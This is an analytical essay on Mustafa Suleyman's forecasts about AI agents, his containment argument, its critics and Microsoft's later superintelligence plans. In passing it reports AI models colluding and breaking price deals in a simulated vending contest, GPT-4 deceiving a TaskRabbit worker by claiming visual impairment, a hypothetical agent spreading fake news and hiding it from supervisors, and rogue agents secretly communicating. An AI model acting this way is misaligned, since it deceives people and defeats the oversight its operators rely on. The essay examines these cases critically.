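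Pi, the chatbot that was supposed to lead Inflection into the third wave, had by then lost most of the people who built it. In September 2023, Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Inflection was not working on autonomy, by which he meant systems that set their own goals and act without oversight. Six months later he left for Microsoft, before Pi had become the "Chief of Staff" he had promised. Inflection kept Pi running under a new chief executive, Sean White, but turned to selling its models to businesses. At Microsoft, Suleyman kept trying to build an assistant that could take actions, now through Copilot and with far more money and hundreds of millions of existing customers.

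### Tools, other AIs and conversation

Suleyman was right that AI would learn to use tools. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, organises a calendar, and installs and tests software. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, the model scored 72.6 per cent and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. Together with the freelance results, these scores are good evidence for the strong version of his forecast, that an agent would work out the steps for itself, as long as the job is self-contained and someone has said what they want.

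Benchmarks don't measure how many people give AI such jobs, though, and the third wave also requires that people use AI mainly to get things done. Suleyman told Bloomberg that language models and chatbots had about 2 billion users a year, but that number includes people who only ask questions.

The evidence on AIs dealing with other AIs is thinner and comes mostly from simulation. In a competitive version of Vending-Bench in July 2026, three models ran rival machines on the same imaginary street. They could email one another, trade and transfer money, and they knew that their rivals were AIs. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). It finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about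 $3,200. (Vending Times and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attach Opus 5's record of $11,182 to this contest, but TechFeed makes clear that it came from the solo version.)

So agents can make agreements with one another and break them. Suleyman asked on 80,000 Hours about a more useful ability, whether AIs could interact with other AIs "to get them to do things". In ordinary life, that would mean a passenger's agent getting a refund from an airline's agent. A price agreement that collapses in a simulated street is weak evidence that agents can do this.

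His prediction that conversation would become the main interface has done worst, at least if he meant speech. People now state goals to an AI in ordinary language, which fits the prediction better if typing counts as conversation. But agents spend much of their time clicking through screens designed for people, and talking can be slower for a simple purchase. At Andon Market, the SFGate reporter wanted to buy a can of Olipop, a brand of soda. Carson was at the counter but wasn't allowed to sell it, so the reporter had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna, which replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. After clearing that up, the reporter paid by tapping a card.

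## How the third wave bears on the argument for containment

Suleyman had a reason to care about agents beyond their commercial promise, because AI that acts makes the problem he describes in *The Coming Wave* harder. In that book, which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar and published in the same month as the interview, he argues that people must keep control of a group of powerful new technologies but may be unable to.

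### The argument of *The Coming Wave*

The argument for containment starts from the observation that useful technologies have historically spread as they became cheaper and easier to use. In an interview for Marketplace's *It’s imperative* (2023), Suleyman gave the hand axe, fire, steam and electricity as examples, and wondered if this was "some kind of law of technology". Nuclear weapons are his partial exception. He said the number of nuclear powers had fallen from 11 to seven (the usual count is nine) and attributed the restraint to cost, complexity and the danger of handling radioactive material, none of which limits the spread of software.

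Suleyman then argues that four features make the coming wave unusually hard to control. One is asymmetry, which means that a few people can do disproportionate damage, for example by using a drone swarm against a conventional army. Another is hyper-evolution, or very fast improvement, which he expects wherever design moves from physical materials into software. The technologies are also "omni-use", so a hospital and a poisoner can use the same tool. Finally, some of them are autonomous and can operate or even learn without oversight.

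The incentives all favour developing the technologies further. Governments fear falling behind their rivals, companies expect enormous profits, and researchers share their results openly. Suleyman (2023) therefore writes in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from the book, that containment is "not, on the face of it, possible". He still thinks it is necessary. If the technologies spread unchecked, somebody will eventually use them to cause a catastrophe, but a state that watched everyone to prevent this would be a dystopia. He does not want to stop inventing either, because ageing societies on a warming planet need new technology.

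Containment may be necessary without being possible, and Suleyman presents the book as a call to action rather than a proof. How feasible containment looks also depends on which of his definitions one uses. In the extract, he describes an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms, "more as a set of guardrails" than a sealed box. He told Marketplace that containment meant always being able to slow or even completely stop any technology, at any stage. Aviation has had guardrails for decades, but no society has ever had the power to stop any technology it chooses.

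The book's "wave" includes all three waves from the interview, along with synthetic biology, robotics and quantum computing. It also includes programs that predict the shapes of proteins, which could help someone design a virus without acting as agents. The case for containment therefore doesn't depend on interactive AI, though agents make one of its premises, autonomy, much more pressing.

### Why an agent is harder to contain than a classifier

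The extract ends with nine questions about how containable a technology is. Is it general or specific? Is it moving from atoms to bits? How fast are its price and complexity falling? Are there safe alternatives? Can it have asymmetric impact? Is it autonomous? Does it bring geopolitical advantage? Does it favour attack or defence? Do scarce materials or skills hold it back? A spam filter and an agent get similar answers to several of these questions, since both are software and getting cheaper, but very different answers to others.

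Generality makes an AI system harder to test. A system that reads eye scans does one job, so a regulator can run it on scans with known diagnoses and count the errors. No one can list all the jobs an agent might be given. If it has 20 tools and uses one at each of ten steps, there are 20¹⁰ possible sequences of tools, about 10 trillion, even before counting differences in what it writes in each request. Testers can only sample them. Suleyman advises favouring narrow systems, which is in tension with his forecast of AI that accepts any goal.

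Suleyman's rule on autonomy is that the more human intervention a design requires, "the less chance there is of losing control". A classifier's label usually goes to a person, who may notice that it is wrong. An agent can also be built to wait for a person's approval, but this is expensive. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and a person needs ten seconds to check each one, the checking takes roughly 2,800 hours a day, or about 350 people working eight-hour days. The company will be tempted to let most actions through unchecked, because every check it drops saves money. When governments banned CFCs, the refrigerator gases that damage the ozone layer, a safe alternative existed, and Suleyman notes that it was also cheaper. Agents that wait for approval are a safe alternative too, but they cost more to run.

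Agents also increase asymmetry. A chatbot can coach a would-be hacker, but an agent can do the hacking itself, and its owner can run many copies. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that if everybody had AI of this kind, it would begin to look like individuals having the power of organisations "or even states". A faulty agent can also do more harm than a faulty classifier, such as a spam filter that loses mail. In 2026 the danger stopped being hypothetical. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) describes an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and swarms of rogue agents that secretly communicated on message boards.

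Scarce resources offer the most hope for containment. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, Suleyman said that people could keep control because AI depends on chips and fibre-optic cables, which governments can police. This works better for training the largest models than for running or imitating older ones. He told 80,000 Hours that GPT-3 had needed 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2020, and that three years later developers were getting similar abilities from about 2 billion. He told Marketplace that 20 organisations could train really powerful models and that 200 million people might be able to within a decade. The number would have to grow about fivefold every year, which seems implausible, but he presumably meant models as good as those of 2023, not the best of 2033. On that reading, control over chips delays the spread of a given ability by some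 years but doesn't prevent it.

### Can governments regulate it, and how bad could it get?

In the September interview Suleyman sounded far more relaxed than in his book. He called fears that governments would fail to regulate AI "just nonsense" and said, "We're totally going to be able to regulate it." According to Confino, he pointed to aviation as a precedent. Yet in the extract, published nine days before the interview, he had raised the reassuring comparison with cars, planes and medicines and replied, "If only it were that simple." He argued there that regulation was essential but insufficient, because it doesn't stop determined criminals or accidents, or reduce governments' reasons to race their rivals.

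These statements can be reconciled if regulating a technology means passing and enforcing rules for it, while containing it means much more. But that distinction doesn't explain his remark that "the same frameworks" would do. He was more careful in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 panel discussion. He said there that existing law already covers much of what a model might help people do, such as engineering a virus or a cyberattack. But he said that no legal regime covered software that acts autonomously or improves its own code, and that diplomats at the United Nations had spent almost twenty years trying to define autonomy for weapons alone. If that is right, his confidence applied to generative AI and was weakest for the third wave, which he was announcing in the same interview in which he expressed that confidence.

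His remarks on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, differ more. He told MIT Technology Review that the subject had been "a completely bonkers distraction" from more practical issues such as privacy, bias and online moderation. He told 80,000 Hours that he was giving "a nontrivial percentage to some kind of existential threat over a decade", but named no figure. Even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 80 million lives out of 8 billion, so the subject is hard to dismiss as a distraction.

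When Rob Wiblin pressed him, Suleyman apologised for seeming to trivialise the matter and said he had been talking about tactics. He said officials who heard about superintelligence and paperclips (a thought experiment in which an AI destroys humanity to make more of them) decided the subject was not for them, whereas talk of misuse held their attention. He wanted ten times as many people working on misalignment, meaning AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend. This is a reasonable account of how to persuade a minister, but it isn't what he had said in the interview, and someone who saw only the interview would have misunderstood what he believed.

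### Acting on a user's goal

The third conflict concerns Suleyman's own product, Pi, which was going to take actions. But Inflection was not working on autonomy or on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own code or training. He told 80,000 Hours that these were the capabilities that should give people pause, and promised to step back from them when necessary.

The best defence of this position is the real difference between an agent that carries out a user's goal and one that sets its own. The passenger's agent is finished once the passenger has a ticket to Lisbon, and the passenger can call it off before then. Suleyman was worried about a system that would find new goals in its surroundings and retrain itself to pursue them. Such a system would have no natural stopping point and no user who could call it off.

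An agent given a goal has to choose subgoals, and a vaguer goal leaves it more to choose. Booking the 15:40 flight involves almost no decisions, while turning $100,000 into $1 million requires the agent to choose the product, the suppliers and the sales pitch. Reviewing the book in the London Review of Books in 2024, Paul Taylor imagined a company's stock-keeping agent that identifies China's stance towards Taiwan as a threat to the supply of semiconductors, spreads fake news to influence an election, and hides this from its supervisors. The agent does all this in pursuit of the goal its owner set, which was not political. A milder case had already occurred in OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4, when an agent that needed a person to get it past an "I am not a robot" check hired one through the website TaskRabbit and claimed to be visually impaired.

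The defence covers only part of what Suleyman meant by autonomy. He told 80,000 Hours that it also included learning to use arbitrary tools and making decisions without human oversight, and an agent can do both in the service of somebody else's goal. He could promise a Pi that acted and still consistently reject autonomy if Pi had few tools and asked before doing anything serious. That Pi would have been useful, but it would have fallen short of the "step change" he was advertising.

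### The critics

Taylor doubted both that containment could work and that it was as urgent as Suleyman thought. His best evidence came from medicine. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that training radiologists was no longer worthwhile, since AI could read scans within five years. By the time of Taylor's review, US regulators had approved 692 medical AI systems, 531 for radiology, and one American job board still listed 470 vacancies for radiologists. Taylor wrote that Hinton had been right about the technology but had underestimated how slowly it becomes products in a regulated market and how a profession adapts.

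The radiology example is a good reason to be cautious about predictions about jobs. It is less reassuring about agents, because a radiology program needs approval before a hospital can use it and general-purpose agents mostly do not. Slow adoption also gives little protection against asymmetric harm, since a single early adopter can cause it. Taylor's technical doubts have held up less well. He expected the gains from larger models to level off, and he described language models as limited to producing text in response to a prompt. That limit no longer applies to systems that work through a freelancer's whole project.

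The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the method in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and that governments should make society resilient instead of trying to keep powerful models out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation fails if even one organisation leaks its model. If each of Suleyman's 20 organisations independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its model secure for a year, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Defences placed where the harm would occur can back one another up. If an email filter, a bank's payment check and an alert customer each stop 80 per cent of attempted frauds, and their failures are independent, only 0.8 per cent get through. Restricting models to a few companies also concentrates power in them.

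Suleyman's guardrails "at different levels" are compatible with most of this, and he too wants to favour defence over attack. The dispute is about access to the most powerful models, and it depends on whether society can recover from the worst misuse. Banks can refund victims of fraud and tighten their checks afterwards, but an engineered pandemic might kill millions of people before society could learn from the first failure. The argument for restricting access is much stronger in that case.

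Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face would restrict agents more than Suleyman would. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they argue that the risks to people rise as users hand over more control, and they oppose systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed some 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. They judge a system by what it can do unchecked rather than by whose goal it is pursuing, so they would oppose Taylor's stock-keeping agent, which Suleyman's distinction allows.

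Suleyman's business interests are an obvious reason for suspicion. He wanted limits on the open release of future models, which anyone could then download and modify, while Inflection had raised over a billion dollars and planned to train a model 100 times larger than the best of the day within 18 months. He told 80,000 Hours that he could see why people thought he was "just reinforcing my own success", and called it "a bit of a total conflict of interest", but still believed he was right. The conflict doesn't refute his argument, but it is a reason to ask whom each proposal would hurt. Mandatory audits of the size of models would have bound Inflection as well. Limits on open release would have harmed Inflection little, but would have done a lot of harm to Meta, which was giving its models away.

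Suleyman has some standing to say that companies will not restrain themselves, because he tried to make Google do it. Google set up an ethics board of nine outsiders, who had no power to block anything. The board collapsed within about a week over the appointment of a conservative whose remarks about gay and transgender people had caused protests. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then backed out of a plan to spin out DeepMind with a mission of ethics and safety written into its charter.

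### From a personal AI to superintelligence

In 2023 Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Inflection was not trying to build a superintelligence, but two years later he was leading a team at Microsoft that was. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) promised a superintelligence that would stay under human control, have limited autonomy and focus on particular domains. His main example was a system that solved 85 per cent of a medical journal's difficult diagnostic cases, while doctors solved about 20 per cent at best. This example follows the advice in his book to prefer narrow systems. But another of his three applications, an AI companion for everyone that would help them learn, feel supported and "get things done", is very general.

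In the essay, Suleyman was franker than in the 2023 interviews about how little anyone knew. He separated containing a system (securing and controlling it) from aligning it (making it care enough about people not to harm them). Because the system would keep improving, he said, developers would have to keep doing both forever, and every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He said no one he had met had "a reassuring answer" about how to guarantee safety, and he admitted that less careful developers might move faster.

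*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft AI published a 37-page draft code of conduct on 14 September 2026, meant to guide its models from 2027. Suleyman described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). He also told Herrera that laboratories should disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties, but pointed out that a neutral one was still hard to find. He declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact. The code can bind Microsoft at most, which is the easy part of containment by the argument of Suleyman's own book.

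Suleyman's language about the danger had changed by then. He called an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction "not really a helpful frame", which recalls his remarks in 2023. But the same month he warned of a possible "catastrophic threat to human civilization", in the words of the headline of TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic*. Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026) reports that he also warned that month of a "silicon species" that could rival humans. In 2024 he had offered the species metaphor as a helpful way to think about AI.

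Self-improvement explains much of the change. In 2023 Suleyman saw no evidence of a runaway process and put the danger about a decade away, by which he meant "medium term" and not exactly ten years. He also said that work on self-improvement would be a sign of the danger coming sooner, and by that test he was right to become more worried. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that self-improvement might begin soon and asked laboratories, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). By September other leading developers were also calling it near (ABC News, 2026, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*). In December the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for urgent international agreement on it (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

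It is less clear that Suleyman has stepped back, as he promised in 2023. Abhijith M B (2026) pointed out in *Really, really nervous* that when Suleyman called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability in November 2026, Microsoft was putting agents into Windows 11. These agents are not self-improving AI, and Microsoft can limit what they do, but they belong to the other category he had said he would avoid if it became too dangerous.

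On 7 December Suleyman told a Fortune conference that safety, alignment and containment were "the only thing that matters", and that Microsoft deliberately stayed two or three months behind the most advanced models because the cost of leading was very high (Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*). He may have meant money as much as danger. That lag is a thin safety margin. At METR's estimated doubling rate, a company three months behind the most advanced agents, which can manage 27-hour tasks, has agents that can manage tasks of about 15 hours, and it will reach 27 hours by March.
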